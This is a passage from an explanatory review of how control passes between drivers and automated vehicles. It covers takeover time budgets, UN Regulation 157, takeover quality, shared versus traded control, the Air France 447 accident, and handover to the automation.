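to stop. The request has to come at least 228 m before the obstacle, which is a budget of 6.3 seconds. Her takeover time accounts for 2.7 of them, and the other 3.6 are v / 2a, the time the car would take to cover its own braking distance at full speed. At 60 km/h that part falls to 1.7 seconds. This is one reason why no single budget suits every speed. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Tanshi and Söffker in which seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

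The figures so far describe only the average driver. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most are fairly short and a minority are much longer. The numbers below are not measurements but an illustration of how this skew affects a time budget. They assume a log-normal distribution, a standard curve of this shape, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, about the typical spread in the experiment by Körber and colleagues.

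| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered at 130 km/h | Budget needed to stop as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| median | 2.5 s | 90 m | 6.1 s |
| slowest 1 in 20 | 5.0 s or more | 180 m | 8.6 s |
| slowest 1 in 100 | 6.6 s or more | 240 m | 10.2 s |
| slowest 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 s or more | 331 m | 12.8 s |

On this curve, 42% of drivers would not have touched the controls by the end of a 2.72-second budget. Even the 6.3-second budget, which lets the average driver stop, would leave the same 42% unable to stop by braking at that rate. Adding a fixed margin to the mean doesn't solve the problem either, because drivers differ most from one another in the situations where they are slow on average. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.82, between the mean takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation.

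The real distribution of takeover times probably has a longer tail than the curve shows, because it includes drivers who are ill or asleep. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't show what time budget would be safe, since accidents may come from responses too rare to appear in any experiment.

### How much time to give

Most researchers have tested fixed time budgets, often seven seconds. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. They attribute the disagreement partly to different situations and partly to different standards of success. A researcher who judges success by whether drivers avoid collisions may recommend less time than one who judges it by how comfortable drivers felt. In a study by Yin and Pan, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

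A budget can also be too long, according to Liang and colleagues, who describe the relation between budget and outcome as an inverted U. If the budget is shorter than the driver needs, the outcome is poor, and she may overreact or crash. The outcome improves as the budget grows past her takeover time, peaks, and then slowly declines. A driver who gets a request long before she can see a reason for it may take it for a false alarm, which is dangerous if she then ignores it.

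The rising side of the curve has good experimental support, but the falling side has much less. Liang and colleagues accept that safety stays high on the falling side, and that mainly efficiency and the driver's experience suffer. They offer the curve as a qualitative proposal and describe the experiments needed to measure it, which would combine safety and comfort in one score. The position of the peak would then depend partly on how much weight the researchers gave to comfort. If they gave it little weight, there might be no decline at all.

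Their alternative to a fixed budget is an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict how long this driver will need in this situation, then add a buffer for braking or changing lanes and for errors in the prediction. It might predict 2 seconds for a driver who is watching the road and 3.5 seconds for one with a tablet. With a 6-second buffer, the car would send its request 8 seconds before the limit for the first driver and 9.5 seconds before the limit for the second.

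The 6-second buffer comes from Liang and colleagues, who took ten of the studies with recommended budgets, subtracted the average takeover time from each budget, and got a mean of 6.00 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because in eight of the ten studies the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so the mean partly reflects which budgets they chose to test. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit. That is close to the 3.6 seconds needed for firm braking in the example above.

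Adaptive budgets are circular in a way the formula doesn't show. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so extending the budget also extends the takeover time on which it is based. The effect seems small enough to accept. When Shahini and colleagues raised the budget from 5 to 10 seconds, the average takeover time rose only from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds, leaving most of the extra time for the manoeuvre.

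Detection range is a harder limit, because a car cannot warn its driver of something it has not yet detected. To give ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h, it must detect the obstacle from 361 m away. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, which would help every driver, including those whose takeover times the car predicts badly.

### How well takeover time can be predicted

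Wu and colleagues reviewed 143 papers on takeover time, some of which tried to predict it. The prediction models use information such as where the driver is looking, what she is doing, her heart rate and the surrounding traffic. Their reported accuracy varies widely.

| Model | Reported result |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, a machine-learning method based on decision trees | average error 0.15 s |
| generalised additive model, a statistical method | average error 0.72 s |
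| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | average error 0.91 s |
| ACTNet, which combines image-like heatmaps with other data | average error 1.25 s |
| DeepTake, a neural network that sorts takeovers into three classes of speed | 92.8% correct |

The models in the table can't safely be ranked by precision, although Wu and colleagues treat the first as the most precise. Each was tested on its own data, and the data sets differ in how varied the drivers and situations were and in what counted as the end of the takeover time. Nearly all the data came from simulators, and Wu and colleagues doubt that models trained there will work as well on real roads.

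Some models simulate the driver's perception and decisions step by step instead of learning from data alone. One explained 99.7% of the variation in its results, but it covered only the acoustic properties of the request and ignored differences between drivers. It might help a designer choose a warning sound, but deciding when to warn a particular driver also requires knowing whether that driver is slow to respond.

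An average error of one second would be tolerable with a six-second buffer, but an average can hide occasional large errors, which are the danger. DeepTake is wrong in about one in fourteen takeovers. If it classes a slow driver as fast, she may run out of time, whereas the opposite error means a driver gets the request earlier than she needed. A model trained only on people who responded also has no examples of a failure to respond.

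The most useful signals would come from a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and from sensors in the wheel and pedals. Liang and colleagues describe gaze tracking as ready for use in cars, although in their table they rate the evidence for it as still emerging and note that the camera can fail in poor light or when its view is blocked. They regard heart-rate monitors and similar devices as optional.

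### When nobody answers

A driver who has fainted cannot take over, however long the time budget, so a level 3 car has to be able to end the journey safely without her. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for this in automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods on motorways and similar roads. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

The conditions for switching the system on are meant to ensure that a driver will be available to take over. The driver has to activate it deliberately, from the driver's seat, with her belt fastened. The road must have no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather must be suitable, the system must have passed its self-check, and the device that records who was in control must be working. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car generally has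 to ask the driver to take over at once.

The driver must also stay available. Under the United Nations rules, the car checks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and warn her. If she does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. She may read or watch a film, but she is not supposed to sleep or climb into the back.

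The regulation counts the roadworks ahead of the woman with the tablet as an unplanned event, so her car must request a takeover as soon as it detects them. The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. A film on the car's own screen would switch off automatically, but the tablet in her hands stays on. Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices delay takeover more than any other distraction, and would forbid them wherever a takeover could be urgent. Within 4 seconds of the request, the warning must become more insistent and include something she can feel. If she still hasn't taken control, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless the system or the vehicle has failed severely.

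Those 10 seconds are a minimum wait, not a time budget. The car keeps driving throughout, and if the driver does nothing it stops itself. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit where the automated part of the journey ends, the request must come early enough for the car to complete the wait and then stop before the exit. At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m during the wait. Stopping at 4 m/s², the strongest braking it should normally use in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 m. The request must therefore come at least 524 m before the exit, or 14.5 seconds at that speed.

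An unplanned event may leave much less room than that, and the regulation requires the system to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. It must also brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. This affects how the laboratory results apply, because in a typical experiment the lane ahead is blocked and the participant will crash unless she acts. A car approved under Regulation 157 ought to stop in that situation without her, so a late response should usually leave her in a stationary car on a motorway. That can also be dangerous, but few of the experiments examine it.

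The regulation is also strict about which driver inputs end the automation, and its criteria differ from the usual laboratory thresholds. During a takeover request, the system switches off if the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that she is attentive, for example by detecting that she is looking at the road or the mirrors. She need not turn the wheel by 2 degrees, a usual laboratory threshold. Many experiments would also count pressing the brake past 10% of its travel as a takeover. Under the United Nations rules, braking harder than the car overrides its speed control, but it ends the automation only if she is also holding the wheel. Otherwise a driver could tap the brake and leave nobody steering. She can also switch the system off with a dedicated control, which must be protected against accidental use, and again the car must make sure that she has the steering.

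If nobody responds, the minimal risk manoeuvre stops the car with its hazard lights on. The car must stop in the least risky place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre, and is otherwise the lane the car is already in. The driver can take control at any point before the car stops. Once it has stopped, the automation switches off, the car cannot move again without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

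Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021 and originally covered speeds only up to 60 km/h. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a list of the amendments, the version that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, because a car that stops in a fast lane endangers the traffic behind it. In 2026 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent a further supplement to the regulation for a vote in June.

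While the rules have become more permissive, carmakers such as BMW have been retreating from level 3. Hands-free level 2 cars are gaining ground instead, and they come under a separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a takeover time of 1.62 seconds at level 2, against 2.15 at level 3 and above. But the level 2 figure comes from participants whose job was to monitor the road, so a hands-free driver who has picked up her phone can't be expected to match it.

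## Takeover: how well people control the system afterwards

Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which may be a mistake. Suppose the woman with the tablet steers around the roadworks two seconds after the request and hits a car overtaking her in the next lane because she hasn't seen it. Her takeover time would still count as excellent. Researchers use the term "takeover quality" for how well a driver controls the car after she resumes driving.

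A driver's hands can be ready before she understands the situation, because she needs time to look around and work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a distracting task did not change how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel but made their driving afterwards significantly worse. In another experiment it cites, driving practice led to faster takeovers but did not improve where drivers looked. Time pressure makes the problem worse. *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis by van Dintel (2019), reports that Gold and colleagues found that drivers with a short time budget still reacted in time but checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often.

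### Measuring takeover quality

Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and found no generally accepted criterion among them. These are some of the most common indicators.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | whether the car hits anything | a near miss counts as a success |
| Minimum time to collision | how close the car came, in seconds, to hitting an obstacle | hard braking improves it, even with a lorry close behind |
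| Deviation in lateral position | how much the car moves from side to side | a driver who has to change lanes must move sideways |
| Peak acceleration | the sharpest braking or swerving | a sharp swerve may be the right response |
| Time until control is stable | how long the driver takes to return to normal driving | the answer depends on what researchers treat as normal |

Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 50 m from a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant and may make them trust the automation less. Liang and colleagues warn that such differences in measurement can lead studies to opposite conclusions.

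### Compared with driving all along

Drivers control a car less well than normal just after a takeover, but estimates of how long this lasts vary widely. Van Dintel cites one experiment in which drivers needed 6 to 9 seconds to hold a steady lane position, and another in which their steering took up to 40 seconds to settle. The two results are compatible, since a driver can stay in the lane while making more small corrections than usual. When drivers had to swerve around an obstacle, they tended to overshoot the lane they were moving into and then took some time to straighten out.

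Few of these experiments show how the same person would have coped with the same hazard if they had been driving all along. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes one that does, by Radlmayr and colleagues. Drivers came closer to a collision after using automation that had worked perfectly than they did when driving manually or after using automation that had worked only half the time. They braked later, perhaps because they expected the car to deal with the hazard. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a then-unpublished brain-imaging study that compared driving just after a takeover with ordinary manual driving. The main differences were in areas that handle vision and coordinate it with movement.

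Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who had a reason to stay attentive knew more about the traffic with automation on than with it off, probably because they had attention to spare. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from what people do while the car drives.

A meta-analysis cited by Schnebelen and colleagues found that takeover quality was better when drivers had plenty of time, no traffic around them and some training in takeovers. Repeated exposure to takeovers also made collisions significantly less likely, so experiments with many takeovers per person can overstate how well people take over, as well as how quickly.

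### Who copes better

Schnebelen and colleagues avoided that problem by giving each driver a single critical takeover. They recruited 118 people aged 20 to 60 and excluded five, for reasons including technical faults and failure to respond to the takeover request. The remaining 113 read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while a simulated level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car eight seconds ahead, and at that moment the automation requested a takeover.

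The obvious escape was to the left, where two faster cars were approaching. The first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request, so drivers had only about five seconds after the reading ended to notice it in their mirrors. Fifty drivers collided with something, most often this first car. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and let both cars pass, and 22 moved into the gap between them.

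All participants also took nine tests of attention, memory and coordination. The drivers who avoided a collision did better on the Corsi task, in which a person repeats a sequence of squares that light up on a grid. They were also *slower* to cancel a key press when an arrow turned red. Each difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. Neither is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and with 15 measures, two such results could easily be due to chance.

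The researchers then looked for a combination of abilities that would predict who crashed. They compared all 32,767 possible subsets of the 15 measures, and the best model used five. The table shows the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on each. The last column is calculated from the overall success rate of 56%.

| Ability | Change in the odds of avoiding a collision | Resulting chance |
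|---|---|---|
| spatial working memory (Corsi task) | +56% | 66% |
| following a moving ball with a mouse | +42% | 64% |
| kilometres driven per year | +24% | 61% |
| ignoring distracting arrows | −30% | 47% |
| cancelling a response | −34% | 45% |

Schnebelen and colleagues present the percentages in the middle column as changes in the probability of success, but this type of model gives changes in the odds. A given percentage change in the odds is a smaller effect than the same percentage change in probability. The model classified 71% of the drivers correctly, compared with 56% for predicting that everyone would succeed. It identified only 30 of the 50 drivers who collided.

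Even this is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same drivers to choose the best of 32,767 models and to measure its accuracy. The model always did worse when they shuffled the data, which they did 10,000 times, but they shuffled only the five measures they had already selected, so this check does not show how well the whole search would have done on random data.

Working memory is the most plausible of the five, because a driver has to keep track of several cars after a glance in the mirror. An earlier experiment also linked it to steadier driving after a takeover, though only for drivers without a second task. The result for self-control is harder to explain. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that people who are good at shutting out distractions were more absorbed in the text and slower to leave it, but they did not track eye movements. Neither age nor years since passing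 the driving test helped predict a collision.

### Sound, light and vibration

Designers have more control over the takeover request than over the driver's memory. As Zhang and colleagues' figures suggested, drivers respond sooner to a request they can hear or feel than to a light alone. They also tend to respond faster to combined signals than to single ones.

An error in van Dintel's experiment shows how much drivers depend on the takeover request. In 45 takeovers, a stationary car appeared seven seconds ahead, but the request came two seconds late. The drivers were playing *Angry Birds* on a touch screen and did not notice the car until they got the request.

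Warning people earlier has a drawback because sensors are imperfect. De Winter and colleagues explain that a sensitive warning gives people more time but produces more false alarms, which make them distrust it, while a strict one rarely gives false alarms but may come too late. Some designs are meant to convey more than urgency, for example by vibrating one side of the seat to indicate a direction or by projecting traffic information onto the windscreen.

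### Requests that say what to do

Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested whether it helps to tell people which action is coming, and whether an interruption just after the request, such as a phone call, cancels the benefit. Earlier laboratory work suggested that an interruption might even reverse the benefit, because people who have prepared for one task and must switch to another suppress the first and then find it harder to return to.

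Forty-five people watched videos of a car driving along an empty four-lane road. In each trial, a symbol appeared for three quarters of a second. An informative symbol showed whether the next task would be to change speed or change lane, and an uninformative one showed only that a task was coming. A sign then gave the target speed or lane, and participants pressed one of two buttons. In half the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, a task that stood in for a phone call.

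Informative symbols shortened the average response time from 628 to 585 milliseconds. The benefit was 50 milliseconds without an interruption and 37 with one. Error rates were below 1% with both types of symbol and did not differ significantly.

At 130 km/h a car travels about a metre and a half in 43 milliseconds, so the direct gain is small. The experiment supports the idea that advance information helps people prepare, but it is weaker evidence of how much such information would help a driver, because there was no steering wheel or traffic and every trial included a request. The symbols also told people what kind of action to take but not what had gone wrong, and a driver told to change lanes still has to check whether the lane is free. Berger and colleagues recommend informative requests and suggest that the car should silence incoming calls during a request, which is easy enough to be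 worth doing on modest evidence.

### Talking before the transfer

If a takeover is foreseeable a minute or more in advance, the car can describe the road to the driver before she resumes control. Nurses and control-room operators give similar briefings when they change shifts. In *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, Clark, Stanton and Revell studied how two people would do this in a car. They put 20 pairs of strangers in a motorway simulator with two steering wheels, and the pairs passed control back and forth 36 times. The person driving played the part of the automation.

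Each pair tried four methods. In the first, the current driver went through a checklist (hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action) and the incoming driver repeated each item. In the second, the current driver asked the incoming driver about the same items, such as what was in the left lane. In the third, the incoming driver could ask anything. In the fourth, there was a 60-second countdown and no information about the road.

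The two checklists differed significantly from open questions and the countdown in participants' ratings of workload and usability. Participants' comments suggest why. Nine complained that reading items back was frustrating, and eight called it inefficient. Ten liked open questions because they could ask for what they needed. Nobody complained that the countdown was inefficient, but eight people thought it was unsafe and seven found it stressful.

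The pairs also passed control in their own way, once before trying the four methods and once after. They exchanged no information about the road in 85% of these transfers before trying the methods and in 30% afterwards. The average number of kinds of information per transfer rose from 0.4 to 1.6. People evidently don't think to exchange such information until they have seen it done, though some may have been copying what the researchers had just shown them.

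It is less clear that talking improves the driving. Sideways speed in the first five seconds differed between some of the methods, but the task was to move left for an exit, which itself required some of that movement. The incoming driver had also been driving about a minute earlier and had only had to watch the road since then. Someone who has been reading for an hour has more to learn from the conversation, and may find it harder to know what to ask.

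### Passing control gradually

When a car blends the driver's input with the automation's, a control transition function sets how the weight of each changes after the transfer begins. The two weights add up to 1. In traded control, the driver's weight jumps from 0 to 1 when she intervenes. In a gradual transfer, it might rise steadily from 0 to 1 over five seconds, so that she has 40% of the control after two seconds. During those five seconds, the automation can soften an exaggerated first reaction by the driver.

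Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, apply this idea to platoons. Cars in a platoon may follow only half a second apart, and a driver who suddenly has control at that distance is likely to brake hard. In their design, the car blends her acceleration with its own. If she brakes at 6 m/s² with a weight of 0.3, and the automation would brake at 1 m/s², the car brakes at

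0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 m/s²

The automation also predicts how she will react. It models her as wanting a larger gap but preferring not to work hard for it, and chooses its own commands to guide her towards a smooth result. Wang and colleagues report that this reduces the disturbance to traffic behind by up to 60%. But small changes in speed are guaranteed not to grow from one car to the next only while the driver has less than 32.7% of the control, so the guarantee ends about a third of the way through the transfer. Blending is also risky when the driver is right to brake hard, because a car that softens a panicked stop will also soften a necessary one unless it can tell them apart.

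Haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the same steering wheel, avoids some of this risk because the driver can push harder if she disagrees. Van Dintel compared it with traded control in a moving-base simulator. Thirty people each made 20 takeovers at 100 km/h, ten with each method. They had either five or seven seconds to change lanes to avoid a stationary car.

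Both methods began with a beep and a flashing icon. Under traded control, the driver had full control as soon as she turned the wheel firmly or braked. Under shared control, the same input ended the automatic speed control, but the automation still applied a weaker force to the wheel to guide her along a four-second lane-change path. The force did not fade over time but continued until she switched the system off or returned to automated driving, so this was more a test of assistance after a takeover than of a gradual transfer.

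With shared control, drivers swerved less sharply and got out of the obstacle's path earlier. They also passed closer to the obstacle, probably because the guidance was too slow. The lane change took four seconds, but a driver who had five seconds and took two to react had only three left. In these urgent takeovers, the drivers and the automation pushed against each other more. Drivers' ratings of the two methods did not differ significantly.

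Van Dintel's main result is that shared control made drivers' paths less variable. Unusually, the study measured variation from each driver's own average path, not from the centre of the lane. A system that guides every lane change along the same curve would probably make paths more alike, whether or not the curve is good.

Four collisions occurred with traded control and one with shared control. If the methods were equally safe, five collisions would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. In all five, the driver did not react to the takeover request in time, and the two methods differed only after the driver reacted. Van Dintel also replaced the data from these takeovers with the average from the same driver's other takeovers, which removed the worst outcomes from the comparison.

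An experiment by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda used a force that did fade after the driver began to steer. Van Dintel reports that drivers were steadier with it than when the automation switched off at the moment of the request, but not significantly steadier than when it switched off as they intervened. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the automation on until the driver takes the wheel, which traded control can also do.

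### Sharing control or trading it

De Winter and colleagues wrote up a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. Abbink, who also supervised van Dintel's thesis, argues that cars should use haptic shared control throughout a journey as long as the driver is responsible for what happens. De Winter argues for traded control.

Abbink argues that the loss of awareness and skill Bainbridge described comes from designs that leave a person with nothing to do except watch, not from automation itself. If the same automation guides the driver's hands through the steering wheel, he argues, she stays involved and can feel when it is about to make a mistake. His best evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left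 the steering to the automation went off the road.

De Winter replies that a complete and silent failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that shared control brings little benefit the rest of the time. On a narrow road, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 cm. Abbink answers that the purpose of shared control is to have a driver who can catch the automation's errors, not to improve lane-keeping.

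Abbink and De Winter also disagree about side effects. In that narrow-road experiment, people drove at 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it, and the higher speed offsets some of the safety that shared steering was meant to provide. Abbink accepts that drivers speed up but thinks designers can prevent it, and in the same experiment, weakening the guidance at high speed did prevent it. De Winter would use a speed limiter instead. He adds that when the system's forces are faint, a driver may not be able to tell whether it is on, and that the driver will sometimes intend to go one way while the system steers another. Van Dintel's urgent takeovers are an example of this conflict.

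De Winter uses an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues to calculate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He gets 10 for automation that the driver cannot override, 55 for strong shared control and 228 for weak shared control. The 99% is his assumption, although he thinks automation would still do well at much lower reliability. These results don't settle the dispute, because Abbink's argument is about ordinary steering and speed control, not emergency systems.

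The two sides end up agreeing that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. Abbink also accepts traded control where manufacturers are responsible while the automation is driving, as at level 3. His argument is strongest against hands-free level 2 cars, whose drivers are responsible but have let go of the wheel. It applies less to a level 3 driver who is reading, because she can't share the steering until her hands are back on the wheel.

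### Air France 447

Abbink accepts that traded control works in airliners. Airlines select and train their pilots, who fly in pairs, follow strict procedures and usually have far more time than a driver. The crew of Air France 447 had these advantages and still lost control of a flyable aircraft. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders in its 2012 final report.

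On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. Just after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. One of the two co-pilots said almost at once that he had the controls.

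The aircraft was close to level, and the pilot needed to do little. It had begun to roll to the right, and he corrected this with large movements that made it rock from side to side. He also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, until it stalled, meaning that air was meeting the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling it up for most of the descent.

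The loss of reliable speed readings had also switched off the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling an A330. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling fast. The warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data behind it. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had done the wrong thing. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

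The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The crew also did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and the cockpit displayed no clear message that the readings disagreed. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly manually or use that procedure at high altitude.

In this takeover, the pilot responded quickly. As in the driving experiments, he had the controls before he understood the situation, and his first corrections were too large. He learned from the signal that the autopilot had stopped, but not why. Informative requests are meant to provide that reason.

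The accident also fits Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they rarely use, though the wider evidence on this is mixed. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator study in which short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different aircraft. In an older laboratory experiment, people who returned to a simple flying task after a year or two had lost some skill and regained it in about 15 minutes, while the crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes. In 2017 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

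The crew's situation differed from a driver's in other respects. They were professionals at their posts rather than people absorbed in a game, so looking away did not cause their confusion. They had minutes to recover, while a driver may have seconds, and there was no obstacle ahead. At first, the safest response was to do almost nothing. A driver can usually see what is wrong through the windscreen, but these pilots were flying at night and depended on instruments, some of which had just failed. Guidance through the controls might not have helped them either, if it had relied on the same speed readings that made the autopilot disconnect. A car that gets no useful response from its driver can slow down and stop, but an airliner at 35,000 feet cannot.

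## Handover: giving control to the system

In a handover the driver is already driving, so she knows what the traffic around her is doing and can wait for a quiet stretch of road before giving the car control. If the automation is unavailable, she can keep driving. Researchers have studied handover far less than takeover. Wintersberger and colleagues noted in 2017 that few studies had examined transfers in this direction, which they said "seems less complex". Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst (2016) reviewed the research for a British trial of driverless cars in *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving*, but despite the title they wrote about control passing from the car to the driver.

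### From the offer to the tablet

Suppose the woman with the level 3 car is joining a motorway. A dashboard symbol shows that the automation is available, so she decides to use it and presses a button. The software starts steering and controlling the speed, the display confirms this, and she lets go of the wheel and picks up her tablet. Wintersberger and colleagues group these steps into three phases. The system's offer and the driver's decision are "initialization", she lets go during "handback" (their word for a transfer to the system), and she turns to another activity during "re-engagement".

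A system may offer to take control when it is unable to do so. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, had 12 people drive a Tesla on British motorways with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed. An experimenter in the back seat triggered a recorded voice announcing "automation available". The voice came from equipment the researchers had added, so drivers could hear it even where missing lane markings would stop Autopilot from switching on. The researchers told participants to keep checking the car's own display, and a safety driver sat beside them. In an ordinary car the automation itself would make the offer, but conditions can still change before the driver presses the button.

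Accepting the system's offer to take control takes some of the driver's attention while she is still steering. In a simulator study by the same researchers, the buttons were on a touch screen in the centre console, and the researchers suggest that drivers had to look away from the road to find the right one. In the Tesla, drivers pulled a stalk beside the wheel twice, which they could do by feel. Lu and colleagues add that a driver may hand over control by accident.

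When control passes, the car may take over less of the driving than the driver intended. If its camera can't find the lane markings, for example, it might control the speed but not the steering. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson's doctoral thesis, describes automation that responds to the driver's indicator signal by changing lanes without checking the next lane for traffic. The driver still has to make that check, even if she thinks she has handed over the whole manoeuvre.

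The driver knows from the confirmation that she can stop driving. Guidelines from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, recommend colour codes with a moving pattern for messages such as "automation available", "activating automation" and "automated driving is activated". The "activating automation" message is useful because if a light comes on as soon as she presses the button, she could think the car has accepted control while it is still running its checks. Eriksson's thesis, which draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for successful conversation, also recommends that designers avoid similar sounds for different messages and make it clear on the display when the data behind a message are unreliable.

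The usual mistake at the last step would be to let go of the wheel too soon. If the driver lets go after pressing the button but before the car has accepted control, neither is steering. In Toffetti and colleagues' experiment, the voice instruction was to push the button and then let go, with no mention of waiting for confirmation.

### What the system has to check

In a handover, the driver can't confirm on her own that the car is able to drive, because she can't inspect the sensors and may not know the software's limits. She depends on the car to do most of the check and display the result.

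The car has to check its own condition, the road and weather, and what it is doing at that moment. For example, the cruise control Eriksson programmed for his simulator could not be switched on in reverse. The car also has to check the driver, whom the UN rules for level 3 systems require to be belted into the driver's seat. MEDIATOR (2023), a research project on driving automation, designed software that combines information about the automation, the driver and the surroundings to decide what the car should tell the driver about a change of mode.

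The system also checks how long the conditions will last. Under the UN rules, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs to issue its takeover request about 14.5 seconds before a planned exit. If it accepted control 12 seconds before the exit, the request would already be late. The driver would be asked to take the wheel again just after letting go, when she might still be settling down with her tablet.

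### Refusals

If the woman presses the button in thick fog, and the automation wasn't designed for fog, the car should refuse. A good refusal would be immediate and include a sound, since she ought to be looking at the road. It should be distinct from the confirmation and make clear that she is still controlling both the steering and the speed. Giving a reason would also help her decide whether to try again, since she can do so further on if the problem is missing lane markings, but shouldn't if it is a sensor fault.

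In a silent refusal, the driver presses the button and lets go of the wheel, but the automation doesn't start and there is no warning. Neither the driver nor the automation is then steering, and the car travels 36 metres every second. The nearest evidence on how long this might last comes from a takeover experiment by Merat and colleagues, in which the automation switched off without a takeover request. According to Eriksson's thesis, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. A driver who has just been steering should notice sooner, unless she has already turned to her tablet.

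A silent refusal is also easy to miss in a record of transfers. Hoeger and colleagues extended the arrow notation of Martens and colleagues to show levels of automation. In this notation, DAi←HA is a transfer from highly automated driving (HA) to driver-assisted driving (DA), started by the driver. By the same rule, DAi→HA is a driver-initiated handover from assisted to highly automated driving. If the car refuses the handover, it stays in DA, and a list of completed transfers omits the attempt. Hoeger and colleagues' separate notation for refused transfers would record it. Crash investigators need that record to distinguish a driver who never asked for automation from one who asked, was refused and let go of the wheel.

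### Handovers that can't wait

A driver can refuse an optional handover with little consequence, since she can go on driving. A handover is mandatory when she is unable to drive or not allowed to. Lu and colleagues' examples of inability include a heart attack and a "cognitive emergency", such as having more information than she can deal with.

Morgan and colleagues describe a chart by Stanton and Marsden that plots how well a person would perform against how well a machine would. In some regions the person should have control, in others the machine, and in between either will do. Most optional handovers belong in the middle region. When a driver feels faint on a clear motorway, the machine should have control. The chart is less help when neither can drive well, as when she feels faint in fog that the automation can't handle. If the car refuses control, it leaves an unfit driver at the wheel,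 but if it accepts as usual, it drives in conditions it wasn't designed for. It is probably best for the car to take control only to stop as safely as it can, and to tell her that it is stopping.

Illness may also prevent a driver from realising that she should hand over. A companion report by MEDIATOR (2023) includes a test of whether drivers would find it usable and acceptable for the car to request a handover when they are drowsy. If a driver can ignore the request and keep driving, agreeing to it still counts as a handover. But drowsiness may affect her judgement of the request as well as her driving.

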